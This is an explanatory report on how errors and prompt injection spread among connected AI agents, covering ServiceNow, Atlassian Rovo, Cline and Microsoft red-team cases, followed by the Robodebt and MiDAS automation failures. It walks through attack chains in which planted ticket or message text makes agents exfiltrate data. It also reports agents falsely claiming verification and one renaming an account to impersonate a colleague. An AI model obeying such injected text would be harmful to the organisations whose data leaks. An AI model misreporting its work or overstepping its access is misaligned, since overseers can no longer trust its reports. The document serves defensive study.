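Take the loop between the security system and the service desk. Let *a* be the chance that the security system has adopted the claim that a thief has Jordan's password, and *b* the same chance for the service desk. After one round, the security system's chance is:

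new *a* = (1 − δ) × *a* + β × *b* × (1 − *a*)

The first term is the chance that the security system already held the claim and correction did not remove it. The second term is the chance that it newly adopts the claim, which requires the service desk to hold the claim (*b*) and pass it on (β), and the security system not to hold it already (1 − *a*). The equation for *b* is the same with the letters swapped.

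While the error is still rare, (1 − *a*) and (1 − *b*) are so close to 1 that they can be left out. Adding the two equations then gives:

new (*a* + *b*) = (1 − δ + β) × (*a* + *b*)

The error's early growth factor is 1 − δ + β, where β is the rate at which the systems pass the claim on and δ is the rate at which anything corrects it. The error grows if β is larger than δ.

Suppose β is 0.3 in two cases, so the messages are equally persuasive in both. If δ is 0.1, the growth factor is 1.2, and ten rounds multiply a small error by about 6.2. If δ is 0.4, the factor is 0.9, and ten rounds shrink the error to about 35% of its original size.

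For larger teams, Xie and colleagues record who reads whose output in a grid of ones and zeros called A. They calculate its spectral radius, ρ(A), which measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. An error grows when βρ(A) > δ. ρ(A) is 1 for two systems in a loop, which gives the result above, and 4 for five agents that all read one another. A correction rate of 0.4 is enough to stop errors growing in the two-system loop but is far too low for the five agents, where the growth factor would be 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.8.

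A human reviewer can be interpreted as one source of δ. Xie and colleagues include outside verification in δ, but none of their teams contained a person. In the two-system example, a reviewer would have to correct a third of the remaining errors to raise δ from 0.1 to 0.4, because that would reduce the uncorrected share from 0.9 to 0.6. The reviewer would have to do this in every round, which would be hard at the speed of BitGo's systems, which sometimes completed a round in a second. An administrator who reads each ticket before the agent does would mostly lower β instead, because a false claim that the administrator stops never reaches the agent.

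The growth factor is a good approximation only in the early stages. When β is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and each system starts with a 1% chance of holding the claim, the growth factor predicts a 6.2% chance after ten rounds, and the full equations give 5.8%. But if each starts at 20%, the growth factor predicts 124%, which is impossible. In the full equations, the chance levels off at two-thirds because fewer systems are left to persuade as the claim spreads.

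The model also treats β and δ as constant, but a system that has rejected a claim nine times probably doesn't still have a 30% chance of accepting it the tenth time. Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a guarantee about a deployed system.

The condition is easy to misapply to a one-way link, where ρ(A) is 0 because nothing that leaves the first system returns to it. The condition can therefore never hold, but this only means that no loop keeps the error growing. The first system can still pass the error on, as in James Lee's case.

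### Planting an error in six teams

Xie and colleagues tested how errors spread in six frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents, arranged in one of three layouts. In a chain, work moves from one agent to the next. In a star, a manager agent exchanges messages with the workers. In a mesh, all the agents read a shared conversation.

The researchers first planted a plausible but outdated notice, saying that a data source had moved, in one agent's starting instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. LangChain is a purely one-way chain, so its ρ(A) is 0 and the growth condition predicts no growth. Each team included an agent to review the work, but that agent didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

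This was a severe test, because agents are built to rely on their starting instructions. It shows how far an error spreads once the first agent accepts it. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, and the agents mostly ignored it. The claim corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task type except MetaGPT on maths and logic problems, where the figure was 46.7%.

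That changed when the researchers disguised the claim as company policy, with phrases such as "verified by admin", or as an urgent security fix. The table compares the average result for these two disguises with the result for the planted notice. The last two columns give the values of β and δ that best fit the disguised messages.

| Framework | Layout | Agents that relied on the planted notice | Runs corrupted by a disguised message | β | δ |
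|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 96.1% | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 94.4% | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.7% | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 42.2% | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 98.6% | 0.363 | 0.002 |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.010 |

These results are a concern for a service desk that takes tickets from a security system. Security alerts are by nature urgent and official, so an accidental false alarm will be worded much like the messages that spread best.

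The values of δ are also very low, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. CrewAI has the lowest β and the highest δ in the table, but even those values would give a two-system loop a growth factor of 1 − 0.02 + 0.22, or 1.2, the same as in the example that multiplied an error by 6.2. This comparison is rough because Xie and colleagues fitted the values to teams of several agents working on data analysis, maths and science questions, and a pair of business systems could behave quite differently.

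CrewAI and LangGraph both connect agents in a star, through a central hub, yet disguised messages corrupted 42% of runs in one and nearly all in the other. Knowing which agents communicate with each other is therefore not enough to predict what a team will do. Xie and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each framework routes and reuses messages.

In both star networks, an error spread much further when it started in the manager than in a worker. When the researchers planted an error in LangGraph's manager, it reached the whole team, compared with 9.7% when they planted it in a worker. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A service desk that exchanges tickets with a dozen other systems is in the manager's position, so a mistake there can spread much further than a mistake in one of those systems.

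Xie and colleagues also measured the effect of delay by counting the rounds of work that contained the error before a correction arrived. The count was 1.0 when the correction came at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. A later correction would be expected to have more work to fix, so the count mostly measures how much work needs fixing and doesn't show whether late corrections fail.

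In another test, the researchers put a filter between the agents that split each message into separate claims and blocked those that contradicted what it had already confirmed. In the LangGraph team, the filter's fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents that took up the false claim from 80% to 18%. The growth condition still held because the fitted δ was zero, but the growth factor dropped from about 1.65 to 1.12, and the work finished before the error spread far. For a process limited to a few rounds, the size of the growth factor matters more than whether it is above 1, but systems that run all year have no such limit.

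### How far errors travel before they show

Real errors are harder to trace than planted ones because somebody has to find where they began. In a paper published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They had the language model Claude read each run in full and identify the origin, where the error entered, and the symptom, usually the wrong final answer. Claude also recorded the hops between them, the points where an agent reused the wrong information.

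The median was five hops, with a range from two to eight. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared about two-thirds of a run's length later. Commonly, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Investigating only the last handoff will therefore often miss where the error entered.

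When an agent invented a fact, the symptom usually appeared about five steps later. Symptoms took longer to appear when an agent misread something in front of it, with a median of 8.5 steps, although that figure comes from only ten cases. A service desk that takes "Closed" to mean "fixed" makes this kind of misreading.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

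Noticing the error didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief, which changed their next action but later led them into a different form of the same loop. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task description, so the restored agent would have made the same error again.

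Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that failed, so these figures don't add to the evidence that δ is close to zero. If agents caught an error early and finished the task correctly, that run wasn't in the sample, so we can't tell from the study how often correction works. The figure of five hops likewise covers only the errors that survived.

The tracing is also uncertain because no human annotators checked Claude's records. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allowed an outside comparison. The step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of that mistake in 59% of cases, and it was more often earlier than later. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the first error and the decisive one can be different steps.

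The study also found an error that no agent made. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the managing agent. In 25 of these, the script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. If a second system had been waiting for that answer, it would have received what looked like an ordinary result, even though the run had crashed.

In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent changed anything in a system that others share, so the sample can't show what happens when an error reaches real accounts. Wang and colleagues describe a run from outside the sample in which an agent did make such a change, in a simulated company. The agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, and it renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting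 that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent's mistaken belief never spread to another agent. But the account kept its new name, and resetting the agent's memory would not have changed it back.

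## How can a stranger's ticket direct a privileged system?

A stranger can direct a privileged system by writing instructions into a ticket. The service desk's agent has to read the ticket to do its job. If it treats the stranger's text as instructions, it carries them out with permissions the stranger doesn't have. Putting text in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. The mistakes with Jordan Lee's account were accidents, but an attacker can deliberately cause whichever mistake does the most damage.

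### Why tickets are risky to read

A service desk can't be very selective about whose tickets it accepts, because it exists to take reports from people with problems. Employees with very few permissions can open tickets, and many companies also accept them from customers and suppliers. The agents that read those tickets work for the company's own staff and often have far more access than the person who wrote the ticket.

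Databases have a similar weakness, but theirs can be fixed. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed database commands into web forms, hoping the database would run them. Security staff call this SQL injection, after the language many databases use. Developers can stop it by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data and never runs it.

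Language models have no such cure, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives the developer's instructions and the ticket as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in the model firmly separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the ticket as data or by training the model to give their own instructions priority. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as developers can stop SQL injection.

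Prompt injection is different from an ordinary lie. If a thief opens a ticket, claims to be Jordan Lee and asks for the account back, the agent has to judge whether the claim is true, and human staff get that wrong too. An injected instruction may have nothing to do with the subject of the ticket. If a complaint about a printer included a request for payroll records, an agent might carry it out, while a human technician would find it bizarre and probably report it.

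Strangers can't open tickets in the security system, but they can still get text into the tickets it sends to the service desk, because security alerts often quote what attackers write. Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email and the security system copies its subject line into a ticket. A sender who expects this can write the subject line as an instruction to the service desk's agent. The resulting ticket comes from a trusted system, and every field is valid.

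### The confused deputy

Programs used their authority for the wrong people long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They could name a file where the compiler would write debugging notes.

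The compiler also recorded how much computing time each customer used, so it had permission to write to the billing file, which customers couldn't change. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a customer who told the compiler to write the debugging notes to the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

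A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. In Hardy's story, the permission checks worked as designed, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission even though the customer had chosen the file.

One fix is to make the customer hand over access to a file instead of just its name. A customer who can't open the billing file then has no access to hand over. This works because a programmer can write the compiler's two jobs as separate pieces of code and attach the customer's access to one and the company's to the other. An agent has no such separation, because the administrator's request and the stranger's text are part of the same input by the time it decides to open a record. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do.

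One rule David C recommends is that a model should have no more privilege than the person whose text it is processing. The rule came from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent reading a stranger's ticket could do only what the stranger could do. This would block most of the attacks described below, but also a lot of ordinary work. For example, an employee locked out of an account writes to the service desk because they can't unlock it themselves, and an agent limited to their privileges couldn't unlock it either.

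### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

Much of the testing in this area comes from companies that sell security products, including AppOmni and Cato Networks. They have a commercial reason to overstate the danger, but their technical accounts are detailed enough to follow step by step.

AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the results that November. The test used two agents that come with the product. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update records across a large group of tables. Only an administrator could use the chat channel where these agents worked.

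1. A user with few permissions opened a ticket. This user could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. The description contained instructions to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one.
2. The administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The agent read the description and followed the instructions in it. It couldn't do the copying itself, so it recruited the second agent.
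4. The second agent read the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the user's ticket.
5. The user opened their own ticket and read the restricted information.

ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the user from opening the restricted ticket directly, but they let the second agent open it because that agent had the administrator's privileges. Tymshare's operating system similarly let the compiler write to the billing file.

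In other tests, AppOmni got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator. If the system could send email, an agent could also email the contents of records to an address outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents could recruit each other through a feature called agent discovery. It works only if the language model supports it, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is "discoverable". Both models that customers could choose supported discovery, and the software automatically put agents published to the same channel in one team and made them discoverable. An administrator who published a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same channel could therefore connect them without meaning to.

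By default, the agents also had the privileges of whoever started the conversation. This is sensible when that person also wrote the text the agent is working on, because ordinary employees then get only what they can already see. It becomes dangerous when someone with high privileges starts the agent and somebody else wrote the text, which is normal at a service desk.

The administrator in this attack asked for work on a ticket but did not review the actions that followed. According to AppOmni, such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools can run without approval, so requiring approval for the record editor would have given the administrator a chance to refuse.

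ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company would make no other changes. ServiceNow did fix a separate flaw found by AppOmni, which could have let somebody without an account impersonate a real user, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The company began deploying the fix on 30 October 2025 and said it had no evidence that anybody had exploited the flaw.

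ServiceNow's view has some merit. Agents that can find help from other agents are a large part of what its customers are paying for, and customers can change the settings. But this view leaves customers with no patch to install, so they have to know about the settings. AppOmni found that most administrators were unaware of the components that let agents find each other.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists AppOmni's finding as research into a risk and not as an incident.

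### Three ways into Atlassian's software

In the ServiceNow test, the attacker had an account inside the organisation. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, June 2025) showed that an outsider could do something similar.

Researchers at Cato Networks submitted a malicious ticket through Jira Service Management. A support engineer processed it with an AI tool connected through Atlassian's MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* says the server had launched only the month before. The model followed the ticket's instructions with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data and wrote it back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

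This attack needed only one agent, and the attacker never connected to the MCP server. The engineer connected to it and started the AI tool but didn't know what else the tool was doing. Waizel and colleagues point out that an automated process could also start the tool. Nobody would then be present when the agent read the ticket.

They also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. A criminal takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing hidden instructions. When a product manager uses an AI tool to reply, the instructions cause the tool to add a comment to every open ticket, with a link to a fake internal page. The next day an employee clicks the link and the page installs malware. A write action can spread an attack from one ticket to many others, where employees are more likely to trust it because it appears to come from inside the company.

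Willison (2025) describes the Atlassian demonstration as a "lethal trifecta", his name for a system that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. But a service desk needs internal records to solve problems, and it has to read what strangers write and reply to them. Willison knew of no fix at the time and found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix.

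In August 2026, two security companies published attacks on Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, within days of each other. The attacks are easy to confuse, but Atlassian has confirmed a fix for only one.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack through an uploaded file. A user gives Rovo a document that contains hidden instructions and asks it to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches the company's tickets and documents, adds what it finds to the end of the attacker's web address, and opens that address. Web servers log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the theft.

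The attack still worked when PromptArmor switched off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with the tool for opening web pages, so an administrator could not rely on it to keep data inside the company.

The victim of this attack has to upload the file and make a request, so The Hacker News (2026) rightly objects to PromptArmor calling it "zero-click." But Rovo never asked the user to approve sending the data. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of the hidden instructions, though its published example uses a file.

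The company reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later and followed up twice. It published on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News found no update to the report by 8 August and could not confirm a fix.

The other attack, described in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), used a link. A web address could contain text that Rovo would load into its chat window and run as a request. If a logged-in user clicked a malicious link, Rovo would search the company's data and send what it found to the attacker. The attack did not involve a ticket, although a ticket would be an obvious place to put the link.

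Atlassian fixed this on its own servers on 8 July, so customers had nothing to install. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by the researcher loacker, records the case as resolved, with a $6,000 reward. According to The Hacker News, neither company's report shows whether the July fix also affected the attack through files. Neither report contains evidence that anybody used these attacks against a real organisation.

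Atlassian says Rovo enforces a company's existing access controls, and both attacks are consistent with that, since Rovo collected only what the victim had permission to see. But access controls determine who can open a document, not where its contents go afterwards. A company can normally rely on an employee who has permission to read the salary list not to post it on a stranger's website, but it couldn't rely on Rovo not to do so.

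In its statement to SecurityWeek, reported in *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Atlassian compared prompt injection to phishing and noted that it affects AI systems across the industry. The company said it was working on further protections and that customers should check that content comes from a trusted source. That advice is reasonable for a file found online but much harder to follow at a service desk, which has to accept messages from people it has no particular reason to trust.

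### An attack on a real company

Researchers carried out the attacks above as demonstrations. In February 2026, somebody attacked Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, and most likely got in through an agent that read tickets.

Cline publishes its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anybody with a GitHub account can report a problem by opening an "issue", which is much like a ticket. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an agent in December 2025 to analyse each new issue as it arrived. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, could execute commands on the machine where it worked, and nobody had to read an issue before the agent did.

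The agent was allowed to read the project's code and write to issues, but not to change the code or publish new versions. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with another automated process that published a new version every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the nightly process would then run them, exposing its publishing credentials. As in the ServiceNow test, an agent with few privileges gave an attacker a route to a system with more, but here the two systems didn't exchange messages.

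In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan (2026) describes reporting the weakness on 1 January and trying several more times to reach the company. In tests on a copy of the project, Claude followed the injected instructions on every attempt. The researcher published the finding on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline then tried to cancel all its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, an unknown person used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, another AI program, without asking for it. The version remained available for about eight hours.

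The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else. With the same credential, the attacker could have delivered malware to everyone who installed the tool that morning. Cline fairly compares its original setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine.

The unauthorised release certainly happened, but it is unclear how the attack began. adnanthekhan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the weakness was public, and calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but notes that this is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) likewise records only that the attacker "reportedly exploited" the agent.

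### One message among many agents

A stranger needs to reach only one agent if that agent will pass the instructions on. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested this on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a particular person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family, and became active every few minutes to post in forums, send private messages, trade goods and arrange meetings. They had already been talking to each other for weeks when the test took place.

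In one experiment, the researchers sent a single message to one agent. They presented it as a game in which each player had to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up the data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes.

By the end, that one message had led to more than 100 calls to language models, charged to the agents' owners. The message stopped circulating only because the agents reached their action limits. Each agent passed it to only one other, so it circulated without multiplying, like the emails between the two service desks. The test group had only six agents, so the experiment doesn't show that the message would have reached the whole platform.

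The researchers also exploited an agent's attempts to check a suspicious request with somebody else. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the normal sign-up. Each account messaged the same agent about an audit that didn't exist, using different wording and at slightly different times, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm the request. When the agent tried to verify the audit, it contacted accounts that the attacker controlled.

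Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been in contact with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, although the platform's logs contained no sign of this.

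A service desk's agent would make the same mistake if it asked the security system to confirm a ticket based on a stranger's email. A useful check needs a source the stranger can't write to, such as the company's own travel records or a phone call to Jordan.

Agents can also make a stranger's request more convincing as they pass it on. In another experiment, the researchers told one agent that it was a new agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask how the new agent was set up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the new agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation.

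Many connected business systems use a model to summarise information before passing it on. If the security system's model summarises a malicious email and repeats its instructions as a recommendation, the service desk's agent receives them from a system it trusts. Even an agent that treats strangers' text with suspicion might then comply, and anyone investigating later would have to trace the request back past the summary to the original email.

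Some of Microsoft's agents resisted. One rejected the fake auditors on the grounds that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its only relevant instruction was a general one to protect its owner's private data. A third wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

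Microsoft Research describes these habits as early signs of defence and gives no figures for how much they reduced the attacks' success. Newer models may resist attacks better than the ones on this platform. But the agents picked up good advice much as they picked up bad information. In a separate experiment, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation about another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent called the discussion a "witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

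## What happened when people were taken out of the process?

When Australia and the US state of Michigan removed most of the people from their checks on benefit claims, the software that replaced them repeatedly treated a person's total earnings over a long period as if the money had come in evenly. Michigan later reversed about 34,000 fraud findings that its software had made alone, and Australia repaid about 381,000 people.

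Both systems date from the 2010s and followed fixed rules, so they are an imperfect guide to two AI systems. But each acted on data that somebody else had collected for another purpose, usually before any person had looked at it. Both governments also later investigated the damage and published their findings.

### The same error rate at a higher pace

Removing the human bottleneck is a hazard in itself, even if the software is exactly as accurate as the people it replaces. The reason is simple arithmetic:

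wrong actions before discovery = pace × error share × time to discovery

Suppose an office gets 10% of its cases wrong and takes three months to find out. By then, it will have made 500 errors if it handles 20,000 cases a year, or 26,000 if it handles 20,000 a week.

The faster office also gets 234,000 cases right, compared with 4,500 at the slower one, which is the reason to automate. Its speed is dangerous only if people are too slow to find the errors. To keep its wrong actions down to 500, the faster office would have to discover the problem in less than two days.

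The same arithmetic applies at the service desk, over shorter times. Suppose the first angry phone call comes an hour after the faulty update flags 400 employees. By then, an administrator who spends five minutes on each ticket will have disabled at most 12 accounts, while an agent that takes ten seconds per ticket will have disabled 360.

A faster process may be found out sooner, because more people complain. The trouble with Australia's scheme became obvious within about three months of the jump in its pace. If somebody investigates after the fiftieth complaint, a fast office will reach that number sooner than a slow one. The total damage might be much the same if complaints arrived at once, but they take time. A person has to receive a letter, work out what it means, find the evidence and persuade somebody to look at it, and the process carries on at the faster pace in the meantime.

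In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in industries such as nuclear power, the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if each step follows so closely on the last that people have no slack to correct a fault. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, one part can go wrong for a while and people will work around it. Tightly coupled systems can have safeguards, but people have to design them in advance because they can't improvise once the process is running.

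The email with the Block and Ignore buttons is this kind of slack. Removing it saves time but tightens the coupling.

Coupling is only half of Perrow's theory. His "normal accidents" happen when several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The Australian and Michigan cases were simpler, because one large fault caused most of the harm and people had warned about it.

### What Australian staff used to do

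Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the country's welfare payments, had been comparing people's declared earnings with tax records since 2004. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious. It didn't have the money or staff to investigate the rest.

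barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. In the old process, a discrepancy was only a reason to ask questions. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the person to see if there was an easy explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these checks.

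Officials saw the unexamined discrepancies as lost money. According to an internal email from November 2014, quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), there were 260,000 matches for a single year but only enough staff for about 30,000 reviews. Officials proposed calculating debts automatically from the tax data, "without verification from employers".

The new scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Staff handling 20,000 a year would have needed 43 years to get through them, but the scheme was to process 20,000 a week and finish in 43 weeks.

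The government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of this saving depended on doing without the compliance officers. Recipients now had to explain the discrepancy online themselves, for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers. It also left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would use the website.

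According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the welfare department sent the tax office a file of people who had received payments, and the tax office matched them with its income records and returned the results. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner whom the Royal Commission engaged to examine the process, reported that it lacked proper governance and controls.

In September 2016, the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. These were first letters about a discrepancy, not debts, so the 26,000 in the example above isn't an estimate of how many wrong debts Robodebt raised. Deciding cases also didn't speed up by the full factor of 52, because the old figure counts investigations and the new one counts letters. The department planned about 783,000 "interventions" for the 2016–17 financial year, or 39 times the old number.

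### How averaging created debts

The tax office's records usually showed how much an employer had paid someone, but not when. Employers could give the whole financial year as the payment period, even for a job that had lasted a few months. But Australian welfare law bases a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight.

If the person didn't reply or gave too little detail, the software divided their total income for the financial year evenly across its 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. The software records A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year.

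| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Claiming benefits? | No | Yes |
| Earnings the person declared | None required | Nothing, correctly |
| What the software inferred | No benefit to recover | A$1,000 undeclared in each of 13 fortnights |

The yearly total and everything the person declared are correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption about timing. If the employer had given the exact dates, the software would have divided the money over 13 fortnights instead of 26 and got the right answer. Glenn notes that averaging favoured some people but overstated the debts of others.

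The scheme gave people a chance to correct the figures, and if they entered their fortnightly pay properly, the software could calculate the debt accurately. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house, and others had stopped claiming years before and no longer checked the account where the letters went. The department therefore had good reason to expect that the software would use averaging in most cases.

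Replying didn't always help. Some people logged in and confirmed their employer's name and the total for the year because both were correct. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread the total over the whole period.

By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

In one complaint that Glenn investigated, the department took almost 11 weeks to correct a debt. Ms C had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She received the department's letter on 14 October 2016, found the website hard to use, and ended up with a debt of A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November. One employer had closed and another had archived its records. A debt collector demanded the full sum on 9 December. On 17 January 2017, after a manual reassessment, the department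 cut the debt to A$507.55.

That took 95 days, close to the quarter of a year in the example. At 20,000 a week, the department could have sent about 270,000 more letters in that time.

### Why discovery didn't stop it

Discovering the errors was not enough to stop Robodebt. By December 2016, newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, but the government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

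The legal problem predated the automation. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

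The outside checks didn't help much either. Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available". Ministers and officials later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove what anybody had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases and continued with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions.

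In September 2019, while two people were challenging their debts in the Federal Court, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. According to the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces, the government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Other accounts differ slightly, and the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* says the government pursued almost A$752 million from those 381,000 people.

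The last term in the formula should therefore be the time until somebody with the authority to stop the process does so. Better monitoring can help people discover an error sooner, but in Australia the people in charge knew about the complaints and kept going for nearly three years after the newspaper stories.

The department never made the savings it expected. It had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, so some of the human work removed from the start of the process came back at the end. Instead of checking whether someone should have a debt, staff were now dealing with upset people who already had one.

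### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace a 30-year-old computer system. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency wanted to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, answer claims faster and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

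Under the old system, a person had to review an accusation of fraud, but MiDAS could make both the accusation and the finding by itself. The number of people under suspicion rose to about five times the old average. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and once the agency had established a claim, it could take money from a person's wages and tax refunds.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed the cases that people hadn't appealed and announced the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

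| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

MiDAS was much slower than Robodebt. Over 22 months, it made an average of about 1,550 computer-only findings a month that the agency later reversed. The damage came more from its 85% error rate and from running for almost two years without a halt than from its pace.

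A reversal doesn't always mean that the person was entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't owed but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The difference is serious for anyone facing a fourfold penalty. However, the 85% is the rate of wrong fraud findings, not wrong overpayment findings.

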